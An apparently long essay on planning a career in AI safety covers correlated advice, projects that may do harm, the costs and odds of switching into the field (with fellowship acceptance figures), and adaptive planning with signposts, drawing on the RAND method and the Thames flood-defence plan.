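Spreading out is harder when everyone relies on the same advisers. Suppose 100 people choose between two approaches, only one of which can succeed. If they judge independently and each has a 60% chance of being right, about 60 will work on the right approach, and almost never fewer than 45. If they all follow an adviser who is right 70% of the time, the average rises to 70, but there is a 30% chance that nobody works on the right approach.

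With diminishing returns, the adviser's extra accuracy isn't worth the risk. If *n* people on the right approach achieve ln(1 + *n*), the independent group achieves about 4.1 on average, and the group that follows the adviser achieves 0.7 × 4.6, or about 3.2. The adviser would have to be right about 89% of the time for the second group to do as well as the first.

People in AI safety are somewhere between these two cases. They read many of the same forecasts, and 80,000 Hours says its largest funder as of 2023 was Coefficient Giving. In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has grown too close to AI companies. If that is right, its members may misjudge those companies in the same direction, even if they work in many different jobs.

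People can also seem to agree because one is deferring to another. Levin largely defers to Greenblatt on timelines, so the student shouldn't count them as two independent sources. In his reply to the Forethought essay, Greenblatt says he usually states probabilities close to what he would believe without deferring to others, to avoid "deference cascades". When several people give the student the same advice, she can ask each of them where it came from.

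### Work that might do harm

Some work on AI could make things worse, not just achieve nothing, which is the worst outcome considered so far. In OpenAI's early years, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) gave it millions of dollars. Critics argue that this may have increased the danger by helping to build a company that now races to develop more powerful systems.

Safety research could also backfire by making a dangerous product good enough to sell. Nobody would buy a household robot that often injured people. If researchers fixed the faults that caused common accidents but missed a rare, much worse one, companies could sell millions of robots that still had it. The overall effect of this kind of research depends on whether companies would have done it anyway, and whether partial fixes reduce the worst dangers or only hide them.

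Hedging across projects doesn't help if each one is expected to do more harm than good. Suppose a project has a 60% chance of doing 10 units of good and a 40% chance of doing 20 units of harm. Its expected value is 6 − 8, or −2. Ten such independent projects have an expected value of −20, and spreading money across them only makes a loss more likely. The formula for dividing the field applies only when every weight is positive, and the best share for a project with negative expected value is zero.

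A research programme could be harder to stop than to start, because people who earn their living from it have reasons to defend it, and outsiders may not know enough to judge it. This weakens the case for starting one when someone can't tell whether its expected value is positive and plans to stop if the work turns out badly.

Independent judgement protected the group with two approaches, but it makes this problem worse. 80,000 Hours explains why with an example from a paper by Nick Bostrom and colleagues, in which scientists accidentally create an airborne form of HIV. Most of them think publishing the discovery would be too dangerous, but one disagrees and mentions it at a conference, so the least cautious person decides for everyone.

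If ten people could each launch a harmful project, and each had an independent 10% chance of wrongly thinking it beneficial, the chance that at least one would launch it would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. If they went ahead only when at least six agreed, the chance would fall to about 1 in 7,000. 80,000 Hours suggests following the median view when an action is risky. This rule protects much less if they all learned about the risks from the same source, and it could also block a good idea that most people haven't understood yet.

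The student's policy job probably carries less of this risk than a job developing more capable models, but a badly written rule can also do damage. Before accepting either job, she can ask well-informed people who think it is harmful what evidence would change their minds. If she can't answer their objections, a side project won't make up for the harm, and she should look for a different job.

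## What does an attempted switch into AI safety cost, and how often does it work?

The final-year student has two offers, so she will earn a living while she finds out whether the work suits her. Most people who want to move into AI safety have no offer. They apply in their spare time or live on savings while they look, and nobody knows what share of them succeeds.

### When a probable failure is worth attempting

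Dan MacKinlay, a research scientist at Australia's national science agency, models the gamble in detail in *Advice to pivot into AI safety is reasonably failure prone* (2025). MacKinlay imagines Alice, a senior software engineer in her mid-thirties who gives about a tenth of her income to charity and has saved enough to spend six months looking for a job in AI safety.

Her decision depends on five quantities:

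- *S*, her yearly gain if she succeeds, which is the value she puts on the good she would do minus the pay and donations she would give up;
- *c*, what a year without work costs her;
- *a*, the number of suitable openings in a year;
- *p*, her chance of getting each one;
- *r*, the rate at which she discounts the future, which works like the closing rate in the training formula.

Success is worth *S*/*r* in total, and waiting for each opening costs *c*/*a*. The attempt breaks even when *p* times the first equals the second, so

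*p* = *cr*/(*aS*).

On MacKinlay's figures, six months without success would cost Alice $25,000, and the new job would leave her $78,000 a year worse off in pay and donations. Suppose she values the good she would do there at $100,000 a year, so that *S* is $22,000. If *r* is 1/3, success is worth $66,000. With two suitable openings a month, waiting for each one costs her about $2,080, so she breaks even if she has a 3.2% chance at each. Over six months and 12 openings, that is a 32% chance of getting a job. Trying can therefore be worthwhile even if she will probably fail.

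For someone with savings for *T* years, the full value of the attempt is

(*apS*/*r* − *c*) × (1 − e^(−(*ap* + *r*)*T*))/(*ap* + *r*).

The first bracket is what she gains per year of searching, and the rest is how long she can expect to search, with later months discounted. If her chance is 5% per opening, the attempt is worth about $10,200, although it has a 55% chance of failing. At 2%, she should expect to lose about $7,500. *T* doesn't affect the break-even chance, because every month of searching is the same bet. Larger savings let her search for longer, whether or not the bet is a good one.

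The result is very sensitive to the value she puts on the new job, because *S* is a small difference between two large numbers.

| Good done in the new job, per year | *S* | Break-even chance per opening | Chance of success in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| $90,000 | $12,000 | 5.8% | 50% |
| $100,000 | $22,000 | 3.2% | 32% |
| $150,000 | $72,000 | 1.0% | 11% |

Nobody can estimate the good done by a research engineer to within 10%, so Alice should use the model to find out what she would have to believe to justify the attempt. MacKinlay also warns that the model overstates her chances by treating applications as independent. Someone who doesn't suit the first job probably won't suit the second either.

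### When to stop

Alice doesn't know *p*, so each rejection gives her reason to lower her estimate of it. If she did know *p*, an attempt worth starting would be worth continuing until her savings ran out.

Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be a strong candidate, with an 8% chance at each opening, or a weak one, with a 1% chance. Her average chance is 4.5%, which is above break-even, so she should start. Each rejection makes it slightly more likely that she is a weak candidate, because weak candidates are rejected 99% of the time and strong ones 92%. After 12 rejections, or about six months, the probability that she is strong has fallen to 29% and her average chance to 3.1%. That is just below break-even, so she should stop even if she has money left.

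How far each application got also matters. A dozen rejections after final interviews would suggest she is close to the standard, while a dozen without any interview would be a reason to stop sooner. Either result is better evidence than encouragement from people who aren't hiring.

*An AI safety career switch postmortem* describes one attempt by its author, a Canadian software developer with a first-class philosophy degree from Oxford. The author took a master's degree to get into AI policy and did a government internship. Officials and researchers said the author sounded extremely well qualified. But after a year of applying for every relevant government job and to organisations connected with the International AI Safety Report, the author had not had an interview. The author now thinks it was a mistake to assume that a clear need would mean there were jobs.

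### What one more applicant adds

Alice has so far counted all the good done in the new job as her own. But if she had not applied, the employer would probably have hired someone else, and in that case she adds only the difference between the good she does and the good that person would have done.

Suppose ten jobs open each year, and employers always hire the best candidates. Suppose also that the average candidate would do $100,000 of good a year in the job, and that ability follows an exponential distribution, in which the best people are several times better than average but not hundreds of times. The last person to join a pool of *N* applicants then adds an average of 10 × $100,000/*N* of good a year. Since each applicant has a 10/*N* chance of being hired, a successful applicant does on average $100,000 more good a year than the person she displaces would have done, however large the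 pool is. With 333 applicants, the average person hired does about $446,000 of good a year, but more than three-quarters of that good would have been done even if she hadn't applied.

The best size for the pool depends on who is counting the costs. With Alice's discount rate, a yearly gain is worth three times its size, so one more applicant adds $3 million/*N* in total. MacKinlay's figures imply that a failed six-month attempt costs the field $9,000 in lost donations, while the applicant gives up $25,000. If we ignore any change in pay after a successful switch, that gives three different answers:

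- The field does best with about 333 applicants, of whom 3% succeed.
- Applicants who count only what they add should stop joining at 120, when 8% succeed.
- Applicants who take credit for everything done in the job will keep joining until there are about 600, and fewer than 2% succeed.

So the field can benefit from a higher failure rate than is good for the people applying, and applicants who forget that they might take a job another candidate would have filled can push the rate even higher.

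MacKinlay concludes, more alarmingly, that even applicants who allow for displacement will often flood the field. But this conclusion relies on comparing a private hurdle of about $690 for one application with a social cost of $18,000 for a year of lost donations. Over the same six months, Alice loses more than the field does, so the difference in costs should make careful applicants too reluctant to apply. The danger of too many applicants comes from people overestimating their own contribution.

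All this changes if a few candidates are vastly better than the rest. A large pool is then worth having because it is more likely to include one of them, and winning a job against many rivals is evidence of being one. This is consistent with 80,000 Hours' view that some paths do 10 or 100 times as much good as others, and with its advice to aim high with a backup plan. MacKinlay replies that nobody has measured how ability is distributed among applicants, so career advisers can't know whether their encouragement does good.

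A better reply to the displacement argument is that the runner-up may do useful work elsewhere. Suppose Alice would achieve 10 in a job and the next candidate 9. If the runner-up gives up on the field, Alice adds 1. If the runner-up takes another job that would have stayed empty and achieves 6 there, Alice adds 7. If the employer would have hired nobody else, Alice adds all 10. A person with an offer can ask what the employer would do if she turned it down.

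Alice can also ask the employer whether it would rather have her or her donations. A commenter on *Meditations on careers in AI Safety*, a forum thread started by a physicist considering this move, predicted that employers would prefer the person to ten times the money. That is a guess, but she can easily test it by asking. MacKinlay advises that someone with Alice's costs should usually donate unless she has strong evidence of exceptional ability. This advice is most convincing for people who have had no such offer. It also assumes that her donations and her new job serve the same cause. One reader who gave only to animal charities pointed out that switching would mean trading one cause for another.

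### How many people get in

MacKinlay asked employers to publish how many applicants pass each stage of selection. One large programme, MATS, has since done so. It is a research fellowship that pairs about 120 people at a time with mentors in AI safety. MATS's *B1 — How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives the figures for summer 2026. The last column is calculated from them.

| Stage | People | Share of applicants | Chance of an offer from here |
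|---|---|---|---|
| Applied | 2,203 | 100% | 5.7% |
| Passed the first screening | 1,991 | 90.4% | 6.3% |
| Reached review by mentors | 804 | 36.5% | 16% |
| Had a work test or interview | 519 | 23.6% | 24% |
| Ranked by a mentor | 189 | 8.6% | 67% |
| Received an offer | 126 | 5.7% | |

Someone whom MATS rejected at the mentors' stage had already outlasted nearly two-thirds of the applicants, which is useful to know before giving up.

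Acceptance rates at other programmes vary widely. Pivotal, another research fellowship, typically accepts about 3% of applicants. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) puts the rate at about 18% for one round of SPAR, a mentored research programme. Selection is also noisy. SPAR first rejected yeedrag from every project, then reversed the decision after two mentors asked what had happened. MATS says it routinely accepts people who have applied several times before.

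Demand for AI safety training places has grown much faster than the field. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* puts the field's long-run growth at 21% a year for technical work and about 30% for non-technical work. At those rates, a field of about 1,100 people in 2025 would add about 280 jobs in a year, or about 440 at the faster pace of 2022 to 2025.

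The headcounts come from team pages, LinkedIn and guesswork. One reader noticed that the historical estimates rise with each revision and suggested that the technical count may be 50–100% too low. Even 880 new jobs would fall well short of the number of candidates. A spring 2026 review of the field's hiring projected that technical fellowships alone would turn out 2,000 to 2,500 people that year.

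Some of those people will replace others who leave, and some will find work elsewhere. By one count, only 150 of 954 AI safety papers in 2026 involved a dedicated safety organisation or funder. Someone who looks only at the best-known organisations will therefore miss much of the research, including a good deal done in ordinary university departments.

### Employers short of staff, applicants short of jobs

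Todd is more encouraging in his interview with 80,000 Hours. He says that surveys show organisations are short of people in operations, which covers management, hiring and finance, and that communications and policy need people too. He thinks it is "very possible" to enter such roles within a couple of months, even without a background in AI.

That can be true even if most applicants fail. In late 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that technical organisations lack senior people who can supervise others, so they hire only people who need little supervision. They put the most trust in having worked with a candidate themselves, or in a recommendation from a colleague who has. Several interviewees expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years, as AI takes over more of it.

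The spring 2026 review describes a similar gap in operations, where many openings attract hundreds of applicants, few of whom meet the employer's expectations. Organisations can hire accountants and lawyers from outside the field, but they want programme managers who already know it, and they struggle most to find experienced heads of operations. Todd's timetable is therefore plausible for a finance director with ten years' experience, but a recent graduate who wants to run a fellowship programme would probably take longer.

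Policy is the hardest case to judge. MATS's interviewees wanted people with direct experience of government, but few of those interviewees were policy employers. In MATS's summer 2026 round, 3.8% of applicants who chose the policy and strategy track received an offer, compared with 6.4% for empirical research. (Applicants could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap.) Government jobs may also require a particular citizenship or living in a particular city. The final-year student's junior post would give her the government experience that the Canadian developer lacked, which is a reason to value it beyond the work itself.

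### Which stories people hear

MATS says that 75% of its alumni from before 2026 now work in AI alignment, transparency and security. That figure covers only people who got a place, so it greatly overstates an applicant's chance of entering the field through the program. If 5.7% of applicants get a place and 75% of those go on to work in the field, about 4% of applicants enter it through that round. Some rejected applicants enter by another route, but nobody has tracked how many.

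"Working in the field" also includes independent research and doctoral study. MATS reported that 61% of fellows in a 2024 extension programme were working full-time on AI safety within five months. But only 6% were at technical safety organisations, while 33% were doing independent research and 22% were in doctoral programmes. 17% had found no job. Most had hoped to join a leading AI company, but MATS found no clear case of anyone who had planned this and succeeded.

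Surveys add another selection bias. MATS had 123 replies to its 2025 alumni survey and warns that they came mainly from engaged and successful people. Its results are also inconsistent, with 83–100% of each cohort at AI safety organisations in the table but 50–80% or more in the summary. Because these programmes choose people who were already likely to do well, even an accurate count of alumni wouldn't show how much the fellowship helped.

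Personal stories are even more skewed. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a switch and 10% succeed. If one in five of those who succeed write about it, but only one in fifty of the others do, readers will find 20 success stories and 18 failures, and the switch will appear to work slightly more than half the time. Stories of failure are individually more useful because they can describe a mistake that someone else could avoid, as the Canadian account does.

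### Savings, trials and a job to go back to

Six months of savings may cover only one round of applications. MATS closed applications for its next programme on 6 September 2026 and makes final offers in November, and the programme starts on 19 January 2027. Even if she were accepted, someone who resigned on the day she applied would wait more than four months to begin.

Alice can usually apply while still employed. yeedrag spent 22 hours on a MATS application, including the tests. Twelve applications of that length would take 264 hours, or about ten hours a week for six months. That is a lot of work on top of a full-time job, but applying while employed saves her most of the $25,000. She would also learn how she compares with other candidates before giving anything up. MacKinlay suggests applying for a career-transition grant as well, because the money lowers the cost of trying and a refusal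 is evidence about her chances.

Part-time programmes, weekend research events and local reading groups are cheaper ways to try the field first. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) sorts dozens of programmes by subject and by how much preparation they need. It also separates people who narrowly missed a place from those who need more training or chose the wrong subject. Many organisations send them all the same rejection letter, so a rejected applicant should ask which group she was in. When she is ready for full-time work, a paid fellowship may let her avoid using her savings. MATS, for example, offers a $19,200 stipend with free housing and food.

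MacKinlay's model assumes that Alice can return to her old job if she fails, which the post calls optimistic. If she needed another six months to find work, failure would cost her an extra $25,000. The chance of success she needs to break even would rise from 3.2% to about 5.2% per opening, or from 32% to 47% over the whole attempt. An agreed leave of absence is therefore very valuable to her, even if she never goes back.

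A fallback also strengthens the case for trying for a job she probably won't get. Suppose she could spend six months pursuing either a modest job, with a 60% chance of success and a value of $50,000, or an ambitious one, with a 25% chance and a value of $150,000. If she can return to her old job, the ambitious attempt has the higher expected value, $37,500 against $30,000, before subtracting the cost of the six months. If she can't, and failure costs her an extra $25,000, the modest attempt is better, at $20,000 against $18,750.

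### Health, relationships and old age

People can run out of patience and energy as well as money. The Canadian developer gave up partly because a year was "a long time to put your life on hold", and had fallen behind on the reading after months of silence from employers. Someone who is already burnt out will produce fewer and worse applications on the same six months of savings, so they should budget for recovery too.

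The physicist in the forum thread had to choose between a postdoctoral position in AI safety on another continent and a well-paid remote job that would allow them to live near their partner. One commenter advised explicitly including happiness in the comparison, and said it would be legitimate to turn down the safety position if taking it meant misery or the end of a good relationship, even if that position would do more good directly. Another suggested trying a few months of remote research first. The physicist doubted that this would be long enough because they expected any serious difficulty to appear only after about a year.

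Forecasts of AI give people some reason to save less for old age, but not to stop saving. Suppose someone would normally save 20% of her income for retirement, and each doubling of her spending, now or in retirement, adds the same amount to her wellbeing. If she thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will make those savings irrelevant, she should give spending in retirement half as much weight. Her best savings rate then falls to about 11%.

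Even that may be too low. Kokotajlo's early-2026 interval for AI that matches top experts ran past 2050, and someone who reaches 70 with no money can't easily recover. Transformative AI could also make savings more important. Todd mentions an Epoch AI model in which wages rise tenfold and then crash some years after full automation, which would leave people without savings in trouble.

Savings Alice can access before retirement are useful in more of these futures than money locked in a pension, since they can pay for a career change now or living costs later. If she needs to free up money for her attempt, pausing new pension contributions for six months would be better than emptying the pension, especially where early withdrawals carry a tax penalty.

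## How can a plan say in advance when it should change?

Before sending her first application, Alice can decide to stop after 12 rejections. She can set that limit more honestly then than after the eleventh rejection, when she has months of effort to justify. A plan for a whole career can include similar rules based on signposts, which are observable events, named in advance, that trigger a review or a change of plan. Military planners and water engineers have developed methods for choosing them.

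### Finding the assumptions

*Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993) describes a method that the research organisation RAND developed for the US Army. The army had been planning for the future that current trends made most likely, which works badly when changes as large as the collapse of the Soviet Union can happen.

The planner takes an existing plan and lists what has to be true for it to work. An assumption is important if the plan would have to change a lot without it, and vulnerable if some plausible event could make it false before the plan ends. Dewar's later book, also called *Assumption-Based Planning*, uses the example of a romantic dinner on a restaurant patio. The host will probably think about the weather, but may never notice they are assuming the guest likes seafood. Showing the list to someone else is a good way to find missing assumptions.

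For each assumption that is both important and vulnerable, the planner chooses a signpost and looks for two kinds of action. Shaping actions make the assumption more likely to hold, such as getting an unreliable car repaired before the dinner. Hedging actions prepare for the assumption to fail, such as asking a neighbour now whether the host could borrow their car.

A good signpost is hard to misread and hard to fake. An AI company's statement that AGI is close is neither, because people disagree about what AGI means and the company may benefit from making the claim. Some events are evidence only in combination. For example, Dewar and colleagues considered how the army would know that the United Nations was replacing the United States as the world's policeman, and concluded that a single peacekeeping mission wouldn't show it.

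They also retell a success from the oil company Shell. Shell was considering an expensive gas platform in the North Atlantic that would pay off only if gas prices stayed high. Its planners worried that better relations with the Soviet Union would let cheap Soviet gas into Europe, so they listed reformers who might bring this about, including Mikhail Gorbachev and an economist. In 1985 Gorbachev made that economist his chief adviser. Shell had meanwhile cut the platform's cost and avoided buying other oil companies at high prices, so when oil prices fell it could buy reserves at half what they had cost six months earlier. The story was chosen because it went well, but it shows how specific a useful signpost can be.

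For a career, the most useful part of the method is its test for whether to act now or wait. The planner asks whether a warning will come early enough to respond before the assumption fails. If there will be no warning, the planner asks whether a response after the failure would still be quick enough.

Suppose someone training to be a researcher plans to take a one-year master's in policy if junior research jobs collapse. If applications close nine months before the course starts, this response takes 21 months, so a signpost that gives six months' warning is not enough on its own. She needs an earlier signpost, a faster response, or a hedging action now, such as taking one policy course alongside her research.

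### Flood defences on the Thames

In *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways*, Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues (2013) combined signposts with a map of what to do next. Their method assumes that every action has a "sell-by date", when it stops achieving the plan's objectives. They call the conditions that cause this a tipping point. A pathway is a series of actions, each beginning when the one before it reaches its tipping point.

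They draw the possible pathways like a metro map, with stations where planners can change lines. In their example, the current policy starts to miss its targets after four years. Action B would then work for only about five years, after which planners would have to switch to A, C or D. Actions A and D would work for a century in every scenario, and C in every scenario but one.

Planning around conditions makes a plan less dependent on forecasts. In 2006, new national climate scenarios forced Dutch planners to update strategies they had based on the old ones. If planners know that a dike will be too low once the sea has risen by a metre, a new scenario changes only when they expect that to happen.

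London's flood defence plan is a real example. The Environment Agency's *Taking an adaptive approach* describes the plan, which covers the Thames Estuary and runs to 2100. The agency checks its indicators every five years and updates the plan every ten. The plan's first step was to maintain the existing defences, including the Thames Barrier, a set of gates that close against high tides.

That step assumes that the barrier can close as often as London needs. The signpost is the number of closures a year, and *An adaptation pathway in action* (2021) sets the limit at an average of 50. The Environment Agency's *Managing future flood risk and Thames Barrier* explains that if the barrier closes too often, engineers can't maintain it properly and it becomes less reliable. Before closures reach that limit, the agency has to raise the river defences upstream, which lets it leave the barrier open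 during higher tides. Eventually London will need a bigger change, such as a new barrier or one with locks for ships.

The first full review found that the sea was rising about as fast as the plan had assumed. *Tackling tidal flood risk* (2023) reports that the agency could therefore keep 2070 as the date for replacing the barrier. But the barrier was closing more often, so the agency moved the deadline for raising the upstream defences from 2065 to 2050. Someone who had watched only the sea-level forecast would have missed the need for this change.

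In *Major updates to Thames Estuary 2100 from 2012 to 2023*, the Environment Agency moved the deadline for choosing a future barrier from 2050 to 2040, to leave enough time for planning and approval. The agency will now choose 30 years before the new defences have to work. It originally favoured two options, but the review found that their costs and benefits were now much closer to those of the others, so the agency kept all the options open.

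None of this proves that adaptive planning gives better results. Dewar and colleagues point out that watching one plan, for however long, can't show that a planning method works unless a rival plan runs alongside for comparison. They judge their own method by whether planners find it useful, which is a weak test. Haasnoot and colleagues tried theirs on the Rhine Delta, but with so many simplifications that they call it a tentative first test. The best argument for adaptive planning in a career is that writing down assumptions and signposts takes an afternoon and could prevent years of work on a path that no longer makes sense.

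### Plans A, B and Z

The final-year student's policy job would reach a tipping point if her department lost responsibility for AI, or if she had learned most of what she could from the work. She can watch for either without a new forecast of when transformative AI will arrive.

80,000 Hours recommends a simpler method from *The Startup of You*, a book by LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman. Plan A is the route a person would most like to take, plan B is a nearby alternative, and plan Z is a temporary way to pay the bills if both fail. If plan Z would be unacceptable, the person should build up a safety net before taking the risks in plan A.

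Its main example is Megan Cansfield, who studied in China and wanted to advise governments on international agreements about AI. Her plan A was to work her way up through the US government, ideally by way of a Washington think tank. Plan B was consulting on Asia or another job in national security, and plan Z was to return to corporate investigations. She then saw a job advertised at the US embassy in Beijing, analysing Chinese social media, and got it. By 2025 she had a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank.

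Plan Z is a real advantage over the flood planners' method, which doesn't have to cover rent or exhaustion. But a person with plans A, B and Z still doesn't know when to move from A to B. She could stay with a failing plan A for years while feeling safe because she has a plan B. 80,000 Hours partly addresses this by advising people to set a review date, or to reassess when important information is due. For instance, it suggests that an academic could commit to reconsidering if she hasn't published a certain number of papers by a certain date. That commitment is a signpost, and the two methods work well together if every move between plans has one.

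Cansfield's embassy job also came from an opportunity she hadn't planned for. A plan should therefore include signposts for both failure and good news, such as an offer from an excellent mentor.

### How often should a person replan?

In 2023, 80,000 Hours told people to update their plans every couple of years. Its current advice is every 6 to 24 months.

The August 2026 essay on policy careers recommends reviewing plans much more often. It argues that most of a person's impact will come in a few unpredictable periods, so it advises planning only a few months ahead and running many small experiments. It also suggests retrying things that failed, because a proposal that everyone ignored in March might get attention by August.

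The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, made nearly the opposite complaint in 2025, saying that people were abandoning projects that might have peaked in 2029, then spending months looking for faster ones that turned out to be worse. On this view, someone who changes strategy with every new model should have chosen a strategy that allowed for better models. The leader's example of such a strategy was PauseAI's own campaign, so this isn't a neutral judgement. One reader replied that better forecasts would still improve some decisions, and that forecasts had already persuaded people in government to take AI more seriously.

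Todd agreed that people shouldn't adjust their plans from month to month, and advised them to look for work that is useful in many scenarios. He wanted many people to keep building their leverage into the 2030s, even at some risk of being too late, because investing in career capital or an organisation can multiply that leverage by about ten. But he thought forecast AI timelines had shortened so much between 2022 and 2024 that many people should reconsider their plans. For example, he thought general work to build the effective altruism movement had become less attractive than working on AI directly.

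The two sides make different assumptions about how much people can learn from a few months of news and how much they give up by acting on it. Suppose a student thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has already changed enough to make another path better for her. Each quarter's news has an 80% chance of looking alarming if it has, and a 20% chance if it hasn't. After one alarming quarter, the probability of such a change is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 31%. After two in a row, it is 64%.

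If switching would gain her two years' worth of work when the change is real and lose her one when it isn't, she should switch only if the probability that it's real is above a third. At 31%, she should wait for the second alarming quarter, but 31% is more than enough to justify trying the other path for two weeks first, if she can. The second quarter should raise her estimate only if it brings new evidence. Three months of commentary on the same model release would leave it at 31%.

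The time lost in switching also determines how long she has to stay on the new path to break even. If she loses half a year of work and becomes 25% more effective, she needs to stay two years. If she loses two weeks, she needs to stay only eight weeks. Someone who lost three months to each switch and switched every quarter would have no time left to work.

Forecasts changed meaningfully within 2026. Kokotajlo and colleagues tentatively planned to update theirs every quarter, and their predicted dates moved earlier three times that year, first in April, then slightly in August and sharply in November. A person who checked only in December would have learned of April's change eight months late. The consistent direction suggests that these changes weren't just noise, but one year is too little to show how often forecasts reverse.

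Both sides can be right about different decisions. The essay is mainly about policy, where people can often change subjects without changing jobs, while Todd is thinking of paths whose benefits take years to appear. A reasonable compromise is to reconsider projects every few months, a job about once a year, and a skill that took years to learn only when a signpost appears.

### Two decisions in hindsight

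In 2023 Buck Shlegeris, who helped run the AI safety research group Redwood Research, decided to plan as if he had four years before AI progress should substantially change how he spent his time. He allowed another three years before AI transformed the world beyond recognition. He called the first period the midgame and the second the endgame.

This didn't lead him to rush. He had spent much of the previous year exhausted and thought the exhaustion had probably made him less productive. He chose the pace of a student starting a four-year degree, for whom each month is about 2% of the time available. He planned to put about 70% of his effort into research for the midgame and 20% into learning things with no immediate use, such as how generative models work. He would also prepare a little for the endgame, for example by talking to AI companies about working with them.

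He listed what would probably have to change when the endgame began. It might be too late for speculative research into new techniques, he would probably need to work inside an AI company or much more closely with one, and he wasn't sure Redwood should still exist then.

This was close to an adaptive plan, but it had a weak signpost. The endgame was to begin when AI companies believed they were building models that would soon be transformative. Companies can believe or claim this years too early, and different companies may believe it at different times. A better signpost would have been something outsiders could measure, such as how much of a company's research its AI systems did.

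His four years end in 2027, when the AI Futures Project now expects a superhuman AI researcher unless someone deliberately slows development. He had chosen a period shorter than his median estimate, and planning around the median would probably have left him less prepared. Redwood later became known for AI control, which looks for ways to use AI models safely even if they are trying to cause harm. One problem he had considered specialising in, how to choose the 0.1% of an AI's decisions that people have time to check, belongs to this field.

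We can't tell whether the plan helped, because he might have chosen the same research with a ten-year plan. He also already had an organisation and a reputation, so a student who divided their effort the same way could get quite different results. His case does show that a person can take a short timeline seriously and still leave time to learn.

Todd told 80,000 Hours that several things had happened close together around 2016: Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* had come out, OpenAI had started, and the program AlphaGo had beaten Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. 80,000 Hours told its readers that it was a good time to start working on AI. Todd didn't change his own plan, but he says he "almost" wishes he had, since many who followed the advice now hold senior positions.

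He had reasons to stay where he was. Building the effective altruism community suited his skills, he was still unsure about AI, and a community could move to a different problem later. Many of its members did later move into AI, so his choice may have achieved more than he would have alone. He is also more likely to hear about people who took the advice and advanced in the field than about those who took it and left.

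A signpost might still have helped. If he had written in 2014 that he would spend three months testing AI work once a computer beat a top Go player, he would have learned more about his fit for it before deciding. The word "almost" suggests he isn't sure he would have switched.

### A plan for a second-year student

A second-year computer science student is making a plan in December 2026 and expects to graduate in June 2029. She wants to help prevent AI takeover and guesses she would be better at research than policy, but she has tried neither.

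Her next step is to stay at university and spend ten hours a week on a supervised AI safety research project, from February to May 2027. She sets a signpost for each of the four assumptions behind this choice: that she will have time to finish her degree, that organisations will still hire junior researchers in 2029, that she will be good at research, and that she will want to keep doing it.

| Signpost | Trigger | What she does |
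|---|---|---|
| AI: how fast leading companies are improving their models, as estimated by an independent evaluator with internal data | At least four times the 2024–25 pace | Looks for useful full-time work, and takes a leave of absence if she gets an offer |
| | Back to about the 2024–25 pace in two assessments in a row | Prepares to apply for doctorates |
| AI: junior research openings at 20 organisations, which she counts every January and July | Half the January 2027 figure, twice in a row | Moves her next internship and optional courses to policy |
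| Fit: whether her supervisor would take her on again | One no | Does a second project in the autumn with someone else |
| | Two noes | Switches to plan B |
| Fit: how many of the project's 16 weeks she works the full ten hours | Fewer than eight | Tries a policy project in the autumn instead |

METR's November figure for Anthropic ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, so she sets the first trigger at four, which a change of method alone is unlikely to produce. Even at four, she leaves university only if she has useful work to go to. She includes the lower trigger because a student who watches only for faster progress will only shorten her plans.

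The count of openings needs a large enough sample. A fall from 40 to 20 is unlikely to be chance, but a fall from 8 to 4 could easily be. If she finds only a handful in January, she should count openings at more organisations.

She gives herself a second research project because a single project is weak evidence of her ability. If a supervisor's verdict is right 70% of the time and she starts with even odds of being suited to research, one negative verdict leaves a 30% chance that she is suited to it, and two leave about 16%. If the first verdict is negative and she worked the full hours in fewer than eight of the weeks, she should skip the second project and try policy, since she has been avoiding the work as well as struggling with it.

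Her first review is on 15 June 2027, after the project and her exams, and she will hold another every six months while she is still exploring. Plan B is a government internship followed by a junior policy job. Plan Z is to finish the degree, live with her parents and work more hours at her current tutoring job.

She also works backwards from decisions that have a fixed date. Many American doctoral programmes that begin in autumn 2029 will close applications around December 2028. If she wants references from two research supervisors by then, she should finish a second project by the summer of 2028. The reviews in June and December 2027 both leave time to arrange that project.

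Then she applies the warning test. METR spent 11 weeks on its study, so its next estimate could appear months after progress has sped up. Arranging a leave of absence and finding work could take several more months. She can't count on enough warning, so she prepares now by asking the university about its rules on leave and talking to two organisations that employ students. Both take little effort. If no independent estimate appears during 2027, she will need a different signpost at the December review.

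Between reviews she saves other AI news in a file and doesn't change the plan because of it. She makes an exception for any event she would have chosen as a signpost if she had thought of it. She gives a copy of the plan to a friend who thinks she should go into policy, and asks the friend to check in June that she hasn't quietly changed any of the triggers. If no trigger has been met by then, she applies for a second research project and puts the December review in her calendar.
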